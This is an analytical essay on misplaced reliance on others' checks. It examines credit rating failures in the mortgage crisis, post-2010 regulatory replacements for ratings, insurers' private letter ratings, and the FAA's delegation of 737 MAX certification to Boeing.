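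The counts may also be too low. In testimony printed in *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013), a loan reviewer who had worked in due diligence agreed that Clayton supervisors often told reviewers that the buyers wanted them to approve loans that fell short of the guidelines. The reviewer agreed that the same happened at a rival firm, Watterson Prime. One person's testimony doesn't show how common this was. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010), Clayton argued that outside analysts had misread its reports.

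### What the banks and agencies knew

The Commission concluded that the banks knew a significant share of the sampled loans fell short of the banks' own standards or the lenders', and sold the securities anyway. It reviewed many of the prospectuses and found that they did not disclose this. The Columbia Journalism Review adds that banks used Clayton's findings to negotiate lower prices from lenders. If so, a bank could pay less for a pool because the loans were poor, then sell it on without disclosing that they were.

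Naked Capitalism's *Rating Agencies, the Subprime Blame Game, and Fishy FCIC Testimony* (2010) doubts that the Clayton evidence is as significant as people thought, since the banks had ordered the reviews for their own use and promised investors nothing about the results. That may have mattered in court, but a private report is better evidence of what the banks believed than a public one, because it wasn't written to reassure customers. The explanation at this stage is concealment, since the bank had reviewed some of the loans, or paid someone to, and did not disclose the results.

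Rating agencies graded pools using the lenders' data and generally did not review the loan files. Coffee found that they stopped insisting on verification after 2000, but this does not show whether they thought somebody else was doing it. They had at least one chance to find out when Clayton, according to HuffPost, met all three large agencies several times in 2006 and 2007 to pitch its services. Clayton's data could show how often banks granted waivers to include loans that had failed review in their pools.

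This evidence comes mainly from Keith Johnson, then Clayton's president, who was an interested witness. In his prepared testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), he said he had also been acting president of Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender, for about nine months in 2005. According to HousingWire, the agencies rejected evidence of bad loans. HuffPost describes Clayton as trying to make money from its data, and an agency might turn down a sales pitch without studying the data. In either case, the agencies knew that loan-level checks existed and kept rating securities without them.

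Frank Raiter, once S&P's top mortgage official, has described a case that comes close to circular reliance. He says that in 2001 a member of an S&P executive committee told him to rate a $484 million deal, guessing if necessary, although only a competing agency had analysed the loans. He refused. If he had agreed, both agencies' ratings would have rested on one agency's analysis. But by Raiter's account S&P was competing for the fee, so even here relying on the other agency's work would have had a commercial motive.

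### Buyers and regulators

There is better evidence that people further from the loans trusted a check they had not seen. In the 1990s, insurance companies and other informed institutions bought many of the private mortgage securities, and specialist bond insurers who guaranteed them also analysed the deals. CDO managers then outbid these buyers for the lower slices. Their fees depended mainly on how much they bought, and few of them were mortgage specialists. Wing Chau, whose firms managed many CDOs, told the Commission that the stability of the ratings had lulled him and other investors into a sense of comfort. The former co-head of Deutsche Bank's CDO business said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models had the right assumptions.

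So buyers who relied on the agencies had replaced buyers who did their own analysis, while the agencies relied on lenders' data. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, banks would have found the securities much harder to sell without investment grades, because each investor would have had to do its own review. The buyers included pension funds and city governments, few of which could have checked thousands of mortgages themselves. For them, relying on ratings was meant to be ordinary delegation, but it failed because the agencies had not done the part of the work that these buyers assumed they had.

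Officials' beliefs are harder to establish, but some central bankers accepted Coffee's gatekeeper theory. A 2005 report from a committee at the Bank for International Settlements, which Coval and colleagues quote, concluded that conflicts of interest were unlikely to be much worse in rating structured products than in rating ordinary bonds, and that the agencies' concern for their reputation was a strong restraint. The report was written before the losses, so hindsight did not influence it. Meanwhile, bank supervisors were using the same ratings to set capital requirements. If they expected the market to punish a careless agency, they were depending on buyers like Chau, who says he relied on the agencies.

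The Commission judges the regulators more harshly. It holds that the Federal Reserve had the power to set prudent lending standards but did not act, despite warnings from many sources. Misplaced trust in someone else's checks only partly explains this failure to use what the Federal Reserve knew.

### The downgrades

Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. The mass downgrades started in July 2007. According to the Senate report, S&P downgraded or placed on watch over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on a single day in January 2008. The two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. The Senate investigators think the downgrades may have done more than any other single event to trigger the crisis, because they forced many institutions to sell at once.

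CDO ratings fell fastest. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of asset-backed CDOs in 2007, and 27 were later downgraded to junk. An index of BBB mortgage securities from that year fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

Ospina and Uhlig give a much milder account of the mortgage securities themselves. According to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, they used new price data on mortgage securities issued without government backing and found that losses through December 2013 totalled less than $350 billion, about 6.5% of the market's value before the crisis. AAA securities backed by subprime loans did well compared with other parts of the market. Ospina and Uhlig see these results as a challenge to the view that bad ratings of these securities were a major cause of the crisis.

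The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because a downgrade records a change in risk and the holder may still get nearly all the money back. Senator Carl Levin's statement for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee puts the historical expected loss on AAA investments at less than 0.05%. A bond that loses 2% has therefore lost more than forty times what its grade implied, even though its owner recovers 98%. The pattern also matches the simulation, in which the senior slices of the first round kept almost all their value while securities made from the middle slices collapsed. The evidence against the agencies is therefore much stronger for CDOs than for the top slices of ordinary mortgage pools. Ospina and Uhlig's total covers several years after the panic, so it is weak evidence of what a bank could have raised by selling in 2008.

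### Rating shopping and upward adjustments

An issuer that can choose its rating agency may ask several for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. This practice, known as rating shopping, inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that each of three agencies has a 20% chance of grading a slice too high through independent random error. If the issuer publishes only the highest grade, the chance that the published rating is inflated is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

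Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for evidence of this in their CDO data, using regressions to relate a tranche's later downgrades to the number of agencies that had rated it. Tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions, and the problem was worst where S&P was the only rater. This evidence is only suggestive, because issuers may have sought a single rating for deals that were weaker in other ways, and the researchers could not observe unpublished opinions.

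Ratings shopping of this simple kind also cannot explain most of the collapse. The Commission notes that at least two agencies rated most CDOs and that the agencies tended to agree. They used similar models and the same data from lenders, so a second rating was likely to miss the same things as the first. Competition may also have pushed the agencies towards agreement, since one that expected to lose business by being strict could relax its standards before any issuer shopped around.

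Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the size of the AAA slices that a leading agency approved with the size its own model implied. The agency often approved a larger slice than the model implied. These adjustments were biggest where the model implied the smallest AAA slices, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An analyst can have good reason to overrule a model that misses a CDO's real strengths, but if that explained the adjustments, the CDOs with larger ones should have held up at least as well as the others.

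### Conflicts, models and the housing forecast

Senate investigators identified conflicts of interest as a central problem with the ratings. They argued in their report that accuracy was not in the agencies' short-term interest, because an accurate rating of a risky deal could discourage buyers, slow the flow of new deals and reduce the agency's income. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. The investigators also found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending and poor-quality loans in the years before the crisis.

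In an internal email that the SEC uncovered, an analyst complained that her rating agency's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped that his colleagues would be rich and retired before "this house of cards" fell. Investigators pick the worst lines from a very large number of messages, so these two don't show what the typical analyst thought. But they do show that some people at that agency did not believe its ratings, which anyone who attributes the ratings purely to honest error has to explain.

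The second explanation is that the rating agencies' models were bad. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA slices. Moody's later admitted that a programming error had given AAA grades to billions of dollars of securities. The agencies also had little history to learn from, because large-scale subprime lending was new and had never been through a national fall in house prices.

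Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, said he had not thought that the agency was getting its CDO ratings wrong, but that it devoted far too few resources to getting them right. By his account, the analysts may have been sincere, but the firm was still at fault, since the Commission found that Moody's lacked resources while it was earning record profits. Coval and colleagues point out that a model that accounted for uncertainty about its own inputs would have produced far fewer AAA securities. An agency paid by issuers had little reason to build such a model. It is therefore hard to treat flawed models and conflicts of interest as competing explanations, and the adjustments that Griffin and Tang documented went beyond even what the existing model allowed.

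The agencies said in their defence that hardly anyone foresaw the housing downturn. The best evidence for this is that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO slices and took some of the greatest losses. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". A bank would hardly have kept slices it knew were worthless. The employees who saw the loan reviews may never have shared information with those who held the CDOs, and bonuses that depended on volume gave neither group much reason to. But the losses suggest that senior managers believed the AAA ratings.

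The shared forecast does not explain why loans fell short of the standards that the banks advertised, or why single-rater CDOs did worse than the rest. Clayton's reviewers could see that a loan did not meet its guidelines without any view about house prices. But the forecast and the missing checks reinforced each other, because rising prices hide bad loans by allowing a borrower in difficulty to sell the house or refinance. The evidence is too weak to assign each cause a percentage, but it is fairly clear that the fall in house prices explains why so many ratings failed together, and that conflicts of interest help to explain why agencies that knew of rising delinquencies as early as 2006 were so slow to change their ratings.

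## What happened after 2010, when rules were told to drop ratings

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, required every federal agency to remove credit ratings from its rules. Each agency had a year from July 2010 to find the rules that relied on ratings, and could choose its own replacement standard. Congress wanted to stop a rating from being enough, by itself, to satisfy a rule, but it did not forbid anyone to use ratings. The Act also created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year, and required a study of whether a public board should assign rating agencies to deals.

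### What banks use instead

Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reform mostly failed, but treats bank regulators as the best exception. Before buying a bond, a bank must now satisfy itself that the issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" for the projected life of the bond. Larger and more complicated purchases need more research. The bank may look at ratings and pay for outside analysis, but it must document other factors and make the final decision itself. Comptroller O'Connor told bankers much the same in 1936.

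Capital rules need a number, so in 2013 the bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula for slices of loan pools, the simplified supervisory formula approach. It starts from *c*, the capital that the loans would need if the bank held them directly, and *W*, the share of loans that are seriously delinquent:

*k* = (1 − *W*) × *c* + 0.5 × *W*

For ordinary mortgages *c* is 4%, so *k* is 4% if every borrower is paying and 8.6% if a tenth are seriously behind. The bank must hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of a slice that takes losses below *k*. Above *k* the requirement falls away exponentially. If a slice takes losses from *A* to *D*, and *A* is at least *k*, the capital for each dollar of it is

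*pk* ÷ (*D* − *A*) × [exp(−(*A* − *k*) ÷ *pk*) − exp(−(*D* − *k*) ÷ *pk*)]

with a minimum of 1.6 cents. The factor *p* is 0.5 for an ordinary slice and 1.5 for a slice of a pool that itself consists of slices. Applied to a mortgage pool divided at 6% and 12%, the two systems give these results:

| Capital per $100 of the slice | Ratings rule | Formula, no delinquencies | Formula, 10% delinquent |
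|---|---|---|---|
| Senior slice, losses above 12% (AAA) | $1.60 | $1.60 | $2.20 |
| Middle slice, losses from 6% to 12% (BBB) | $8.00 | $11.70 | $82.50 |

The largest change is to CDOs. Suppose an issuer pools many such middle slices and sells the top 88% of the new pool as AAA securities. The ratings rule required a bank to hold $1.60 of capital per $100 of these securities, while the formula requires about $19.30, even with no delinquencies. Banks therefore no longer save capital by buying repackaged middle slices, whatever their rating.

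The formula requires more capital when borrowers miss payments, but it doesn't measure how carefully the loans were made, so applying it doesn't require reading loan files. If one lender verified its borrowers' incomes and another did not, their loan pools need the same capital until borrowers fall behind.

### Europe keeps the ratings and supervises the agencies

The European Union left ratings in its capital rules and put the rating agencies under a single supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which has registered, inspected and fined them since 2011. In 2021 it fined Moody's €3.7 million for failures over conflicts of interest. EU law also bars financial firms from relying solely or mechanically on ratings. The EU had planned to remove references to ratings from its own laws by 2020 if it could find suitable alternatives, but Partnoy cites research showing that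 European financial institutions resisted.

ESMA may not interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them, a limit much like the one in the US Act of 2006. But European and British bank supervisors can decide how much weight a grade carries. A Fitch representative described the procedure to US insurance regulators, according to the *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the US states set common insurance rules. The supervisors look at how many bonds with a given grade from a given agency defaulted within three years, compare that with an official benchmark, and assign the grade to a step on their own scale. If one agency's A-rated bonds default as often as other agencies' BBB bonds, a supervisor can give that agency's A the same weight as the others' BBB.

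This is a back-check, a second measurement that tests an assessor's report, and it lets the agency use any method. Its weakness is that it needs a record of defaults. In 2006, after years of rising house prices, subprime ratings would probably have passed a three-year default count.

### Insurers and their mortgage securities

Section 939A does not bind the states, but state insurance regulators had already stopped using ratings for mortgage securities. By 2009, downgrades of these securities were about to raise insurers' capital requirements steeply, so the NAIC hired the investment firm PIMCO, and later BlackRock for securities backed by commercial property loans, to estimate how much each security would lose. An insurer's capital requirement then depended on how that estimate compared with the security's value in the insurer's accounts.

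The change had some logic. A downgraded bond may still lose very little, as many senior slices did, though regulators could not have been sure in 2009 that those losses would be small. An insurer that had written a bond down to 70 cents on the dollar had already absorbed much of the loss.

But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. Take a bond with a face value of $100 that has an even chance of repaying $90 or $50. A good model would give an expected repayment of $70. If the insurer carries the bond at $70, no further loss is expected, so the insurer needs almost no capital against it, even though it has an even chance of losing another $20. Becker and Opp (2013) identify this flaw in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* and note that the new system treated many of the bonds as riskless. They calculate that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage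 securities in 2012, 81% less than the $19.36 billion the old system would have required.

Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the lower requirements made insurers much more likely to keep a downgraded mortgage security than any other downgraded asset, especially if the insurers were short of capital. Cut-offs in the new rules let the economists compare similar holdings that received different treatment. According to the 2020 version of the paper, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield (low-rated) assets in insurers' bond portfolios by 2015, mainly because insurers had stopped selling them.

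The NAIC used PIMCO's and BlackRock's estimates of the average loss as if they measured risk, but that doesn't mean the estimates were wrong. The NAIC could also argue that the relief did some good, since it spared insurers from selling into a panic.

### Ratings that only the buyer sees

For most other bonds, state regulators still convert a rating from an approved agency directly into an NAIC designation, which sets the capital charge. The insurer doesn't have to submit the bond to the NAIC's own analysts in the Securities Valuation Office (SVO). The rating can also be a private letter rating, which the agency discloses only to the party that pays for it and perhaps a few others. Insurers use these ratings mainly for private credit, which is lending arranged outside the public bond markets, and say they need to keep borrowers' information confidential.

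US insurers' holdings of privately rated securities rose from $190 billion in 2020 to $352 billion in 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that life insurers alone held $478 billion by 2025, about 8% of their general account assets. Small and mid-sized agencies, rather than the three large ones, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to an SEC estimate cited in Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

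A change in capital rules probably encouraged the growth in private ratings. Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six categories, so a AAA bond and an A− bond needed the same capital. It then moved to 20 categories, one for each notch on the rating scale (A and A− are one notch apart). The new charges matched risk more closely, but they also gave insurers a reason to seek a rating even one notch higher. Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that the insurers facing the largest increases in capital charges also increased their use of private ratings the most. Large insurers began increasing their use in 2018, soon after the NAIC proposed the change. If confidentiality were the only motive, insurers that gained from the new charges should have increased their use by about as much.

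### Are private ratings too high?

The NAIC's analysts looked at 109 securities that had an SVO designation and moved to a private rating in 2023. About 97% received a private rating higher than their SVO designation, by an average of 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the gap averaged 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones.

These figures almost certainly exaggerate the typical gap. An insurer has the most reason to seek a private rating when it thinks the SVO has been harsh, so the sample of 109 securities is weighted toward disagreements. The comparison also doesn't show whether the SVO or the agency was right. The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025 for "further editorial work", saying that readers could misconstrue or misuse its information (NAIC, 2025).

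Later defaults are a better test. Drexler and Polacek studied about 10,000 privately rated securities and 76,000 publicly rated ones that life insurers bought from 2020. Among investment-grade securities, 0.43% of the privately rated ones defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. Among speculative-grade securities, the rates were similar, at 0.80% for the privately rated and 0.87% for the publicly rated. These estimates are rough because only 64 privately rated securities defaulted and the study counts any security in the NAIC's lowest category as a default.

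The buyers seem to have known about the extra risk. At purchase, privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade and similar terms. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for yield, knowing that a bond was privately rated added almost no information about its chance of default. Part of the extra yield compensates for the difficulty of selling such bonds, so not all of the gap reflects inflated ratings. In the mortgage case, some buyers trusted a AAA grade that they could not check. Here the insurer demanded a yield that reflected the real risk, while holding capital based on the grade.

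Columbia Business School researchers reached a similar conclusion in a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). A Morningstar executive objected in The Royal Gazette that the paper groups all the agencies together. He has an interest in the matter, but the NAIC's different results for small and large agencies suggest that his objection has some merit.

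The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) found that insurers with more private debt are not financially weaker. Ratings could still be inflated, since a life insurer can be wrong about part of 8% of its assets and remain sound. A long recession would test both findings more severely than the years since 2020 have.

### The insurance regulators' response

The NAIC has tightened its rules on private ratings in stages. Insurers first had to prove that a private rating existed, and from 2022 they also had to file a report giving the agency's reasons for it. Since 2024, a security without such a report gets a designation equivalent to CCC, which carries a capital charge of 23.8%. Some agencies' reports contained no substantive analysis, so the NAIC amended the rule to require it.

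In November 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings, public or private. If an SVO committee thinks a rating is unreasonable, it asks the insurers that hold the security for information and makes its own assessment. It can ask for the rating's removal only if its assessment differs from the rating by at least three notches. A group of state regulators then hears both sides and votes. The average gap in the NAIC's comparison was 2.74 notches, which is below this threshold. The procedure was due to start in January 2026, but the NAIC did not report that the basic system was working until August.

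Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), who all work for the NAIC, describe the procedure in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* as a safeguard for "only the most egregious circumstances". They acknowledge that an agency needs only NRSRO status to qualify as a provider of ratings to the NAIC, "meaning regulators are relying on them with no oversight".

To change that, the NAIC hired the accounting firm PwC to help design a test of whether equal grades from different agencies mean the same thing. The proposal, published in May 2026, would compare defaults and rating changes across agencies and re-examine samples of individual securities. S&P warned that a regulator that penalises disagreement will encourage agencies to copy one another and make the same mistakes. That is a fair description of what happened with mortgage ratings. Moody's thought a three-notch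 tolerance was too wide because it leaves room for rating shopping. Both companies compete with the smaller agencies that issue most private ratings. In August the regulators sent the proposal back for revision.

Several commenters said the SEC already supervises the agencies. But the 2006 Act still bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, and Partnoy complains that the SEC's published examination findings mostly omit the agencies' names. Moody's wanted the NAIC to consider only SEC cases that had been fully decided. Carrie Mears, an Iowa regulator, asked how the states could rely on the SEC if they had to wait years to use its information. She was especially worried about new kinds of investment that have little history and a rating from only one agency.

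Her question shows how circular reliance could arise here, if state regulators relied on the SEC to vet agencies whose ratings the SEC is not allowed to judge. It is also evidence that they have avoided this, because they know that the SEC does not check the ratings. They still use the ratings because they depend on them. In June 2026 an intruder gained access to NAIC data, and some agencies stopped sending their ratings. The NAIC had to suspend every designation based on a rating, and the agencies' feeds were not fully restored until August.

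### Why reliance continued

Partnoy calls the persistence of ratings "stickiness" and gives several reasons for it. Congress left ratings in some of its own laws, including one that requires certain highway projects to have investment-grade ratings from two agencies to receive federal credit. Federal agencies added new references to ratings, such as a BBB− cut-off in a 2016 telecommunications rule. Section 939A did not apply to state law or international bank rules. Many investors also put ratings into their own policies. In 2015, for example, CalPERS, California's public pension fund, authorised only Moody's, S&P and Fitch as outside rating agencies.

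Moody's shares rose by about 355% between the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose by 112%. That fits Mennillo and Sinclair's view that markets want a common yardstick whether or not a rule requires one. If ratings were mainly a regulatory licence, demand for them should have fallen after the Act. But enough rules kept their references to ratings to make this a poor test of the licence theory, and slow-changing practices can explain almost any delay in that fall.

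Private letter ratings are a better test of the licence theory. Outsiders cannot see them, so the ratings are of little use as a common yardstick, and their value to an insurer must come largely from reducing the capital it has to hold. As the theory predicts, their use grew, fastest among insurers whose capital requirements rose most. The evidence is weaker for Partnoy's stronger claim, that ratings carry little or no information. In Drexler and Polacek's data, lower public grades went with higher default rates, while private grades carried little information. Partnoy replies to such evidence that anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce grades that correlate with defaults.

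The Federal Reserve also used credit ratings in an emergency, when it had to sort hundreds of companies within weeks and ratings were already available. Its corporate bond-buying programme, set up in March 2020, generally required issuers to have been rated at least BBB− on 22 March. Ford lost its investment-grade rating three days later but qualified under an exception for recently downgraded companies still rated at least BB−.

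Partnoy recommends that regulators and investors make more use of market prices and their own analysis. Market prices would have given little warning in 2006, when investors accepted only slightly more yield on AAA mortgage products than on AAA corporate bonds. Banks that do their own analysis can be tempted to understate risk, just as rating agencies can. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied German banks that were allowed to set their capital with internal models. They found that these banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with the most to gain underreported it most.

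Official models also have problems, as the 2009 insurance reform showed. In 2023 the NAIC decided to have its staff model collateralized loan obligations, which are slices of pools of company loans, instead of relying on ratings. It postponed the change several times. The American Academy of Actuaries then studied the NAIC's model and recommended keeping ratings, with an extra capital charge for certain thin slices rated BBB− or lower. Three NAIC committees approved the actuaries' proposal in June and July 2026, and in August regulators published a draft rule that would drop the modelling requirement.

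## How the FAA delegates certification to manufacturers

The FAA must approve every US-made aircraft design before anyone may sell or fly the aircraft in the United States, but federal law lets it delegate much of that work. Unlike a rating agency, an aircraft manufacturer's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit makes decisions that legally belong to the FAA.

### Showing and finding

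A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design, and the later approvals to build the aircraft and to fly each one depend on it. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended certificate. It applied in January 2012 (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2020).

The applicant and the FAA first settle which rules apply, since a new version of an old design doesn't have to meet every current rule. They then agree on how the applicant will show that it meets each rule, and the applicant records this in certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, describes the whole process as a negotiation. The two sides record the negotiation in "issue papers"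 and must close all of them before the FAA can grant the certificate.

The applicant must show that its design complies with the rules, and someone acting for the FAA must find that the showing is adequate. If a rule requires a seat to withstand a certain load, for example, a company engineer loads a seat, measures what happens and writes a report. The test and report are the showing. Another person makes the finding by deciding whether the test reproduced the conditions in the rule and whether the seat passed. That person may be an FAA engineer, a private individual appointed by the FAA, or a member of the manufacturer's own Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit.

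The FAA can also let the unit accept the certification plans, so the company's employees decide both whether a test is the right one and whether the aircraft passed it. The main public account of the MAX's certification is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff. It quotes the international panel's estimate that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's plans to Boeing, and more later. This did not seem to be common practice, though the panel had not looked closely at other manufacturers.

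A finding covers only compliance with a particular rule, so it does not establish that the aircraft is safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that Boeing presented each change to the aircraft separately, in relation to the specific regulation it affected. Some Boeing engineers described their task as meeting requirements and may not have understood why those requirements existed. A unit member could therefore make every finding correctly and still approve an aircraft with a dangerous interaction between two systems.

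### From individual designees to the company's unit

The FAA used to rely heavily on designated engineering representatives, private individuals it appointed itself. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were consultants with several clients. Since 1956 the FAA had also set up separate schemes for delegating authority to manufacturers, repair stations and airlines, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). In 2005 it created the ODA programme to combine these schemes and standardise its supervision, and by November 2009 every delegated company had to use it. The FAA expected many designees at large manufacturers to give up their individual appointments and join their employer's unit.

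For an engineer at Boeing, the move changed the reporting lines as follows:

| | Individual designee | Member of Boeing's ODA unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who reviews the engineer's work | An FAA contact | Boeing, with FAA checks on a sample |
| Who hears about a problem | The FAA contact | Boeing managers and advisers, who decide what to pass on |
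| Who pays the engineer | Boeing | Boeing |

The conflict of interest over pay therefore predated the ODA programme. The programme weakened the engineer's direct tie to the FAA, which had partly offset that conflict. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems, cited by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the FAA rarely removed designees and in one case took more than three years to do so.

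The layer of managers and advisers had the sensible purpose of reducing the number of queries that reached the FAA's technical experts. But unit members could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clarify a documented method of compliance, and no rule required them to report wider concerns. The committee found several cases during the MAX's development in which unit members knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In some, colleagues at Boeing had explained the concern away. Designees under the old system could also have kept quiet, but their regular contact with the FAA gave such concerns more chances to come up.

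### How many people supervised the unit

Boeing had about 1,500 unit members. The international panel counted 45 FAA employees in the Seattle office that supervised them, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee cites another official count of 42 employees, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. By either count, there were more than 60 unit members for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

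A ratio like this can be adequate if the supervisors choose carefully what to examine. The 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General suggests that, across the ODA programme, they often did not. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the FAA's behalf and reviewed nine of them in a year, partly because of limits on travel and staff. The auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been appropriate.

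If 20 of those 400 people were doing poor work, a random sample of nine would miss all 20 about 63% of the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them all about 4% of the time. Both percentages would be higher if the inspector sometimes failed to recognise poor work.

The auditors also looked at 123 findings from the FAA's own audits of five companies and judged roughly half to be minor, such as paperwork errors. In one case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to resolve a problem with informal notes left in a project folder. On the six oversight teams that the auditors reviewed, 70 of 159 engineers and inspectors did not complete the minimum number of inspections in 2014, partly because they misunderstood the rule. The FAA also did not know whether its Boeing office had enough people, because it had left that office out of its staffing model.

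### Pressure for more delegation

The Inspector General had already reported in late 2011 that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement duties under the programme, and that some offices did not track unit members who performed poorly.

A few months later, Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which required the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA set up a committee chaired by one of its managers, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. In May 2012 the committee recommended that the FAA expand the programme and use it fully. In 2015 manufacturers still wanted more delegation, while union representatives told congressional investigators that the FAA had too few people to oversee the designees it already had.

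The FAA made the recommendations part of a wider reorganisation, which took effect in July 2017. It had certified the MAX four months earlier, so the reorganisation cannot explain what happened to the aircraft. But the 2012 law and the committee's advice show what changes Congress and the industry were pushing for while Boeing and the FAA were dividing up the certification work.

### Arguments for delegation

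The industry is too large for the FAA to certify everything itself. The 2015 audit counted about 1,600 approved manufacturers and more than 200,000 aircraft, while the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors in its certification offices. A manufacturer's engineers also know its products better than a government engineer can, which is why aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. If company employees handle familiar, low-risk designs, the FAA's specialists can concentrate on new or critical ones.

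Supporters can also point to the safety record. In August 2018 the FAA said that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year.

These figures support delegation in general better than they support the ODA programme. The improvement began under the older system, and most aircraft in service after 2010 had designs that predated ODA. The figures also cover only US airlines, so they exclude both MAX crashes, even though airlines all over the world fly aircraft with FAA type certificates.

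The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee thinks the record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. It notes that the 787 Dreamliner, which Boeing also developed under the ODA programme, had two battery incidents in January 2013 that led the FAA to ground it. The 787 is a weak example, though, because the FAA had taken a direct interest in the batteries, setting nine special conditions for them in 2007. Accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed this omission in its review.

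AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the international panel's view that, with enough FAA involvement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". But the panel doubted that the FAA had been involved enough in the MAX.

### Arguments against delegation

One objection is that unit members have divided loyalties. Before it certified the MAX, the FAA had already found that this caused trouble. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, which showed that people meant to represent the FAA had been representing the company. To settle, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. The settlement stated that the people in the ODA unit's top two jobs "will not advocate" for Boeing.

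In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which got the survey from a whistleblower. A CNBC story reposted by Grams luftfartsblogg (2019) reports 523 responses, with about a third of respondents feeling potential pressure. Two former heads of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

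There is good evidence that many unit members felt pressure, but much weaker evidence that pressure changed particular findings. The survey does not show that anyone approved a bad design because of pressure. It was not specifically about the MAX, and employees with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The Inspector General also found evidence of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members while the company was seeking the MAX's certification. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that none of those problems related directly to work on that aircraft, but they were serious enough for the FAA to take formal action against Boeing in November 2018 (FlyerTalk, *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*).

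Delegation can also weaken the regulator's expertise. An engineer who reads summaries of other people's tests gets less practice at judging a test than one who runs or witnesses it. The international panel thought that FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance on the MAX because they weren't involved enough, and it noted that some were new to the work. Over time, this loss of expertise strengthens the original reason for delegating, because the FAA has to leave to Boeing the work its own engineers can't do.

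FAA employees seem to share some of these worries. In a contractor's survey from October 2019 to February 2020, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that the FAA did not delegate appropriately. One employee said meeting with Boeing was like showing up "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and they did so after both crashes, when the FAA's relationship with Boeing was in the news. In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

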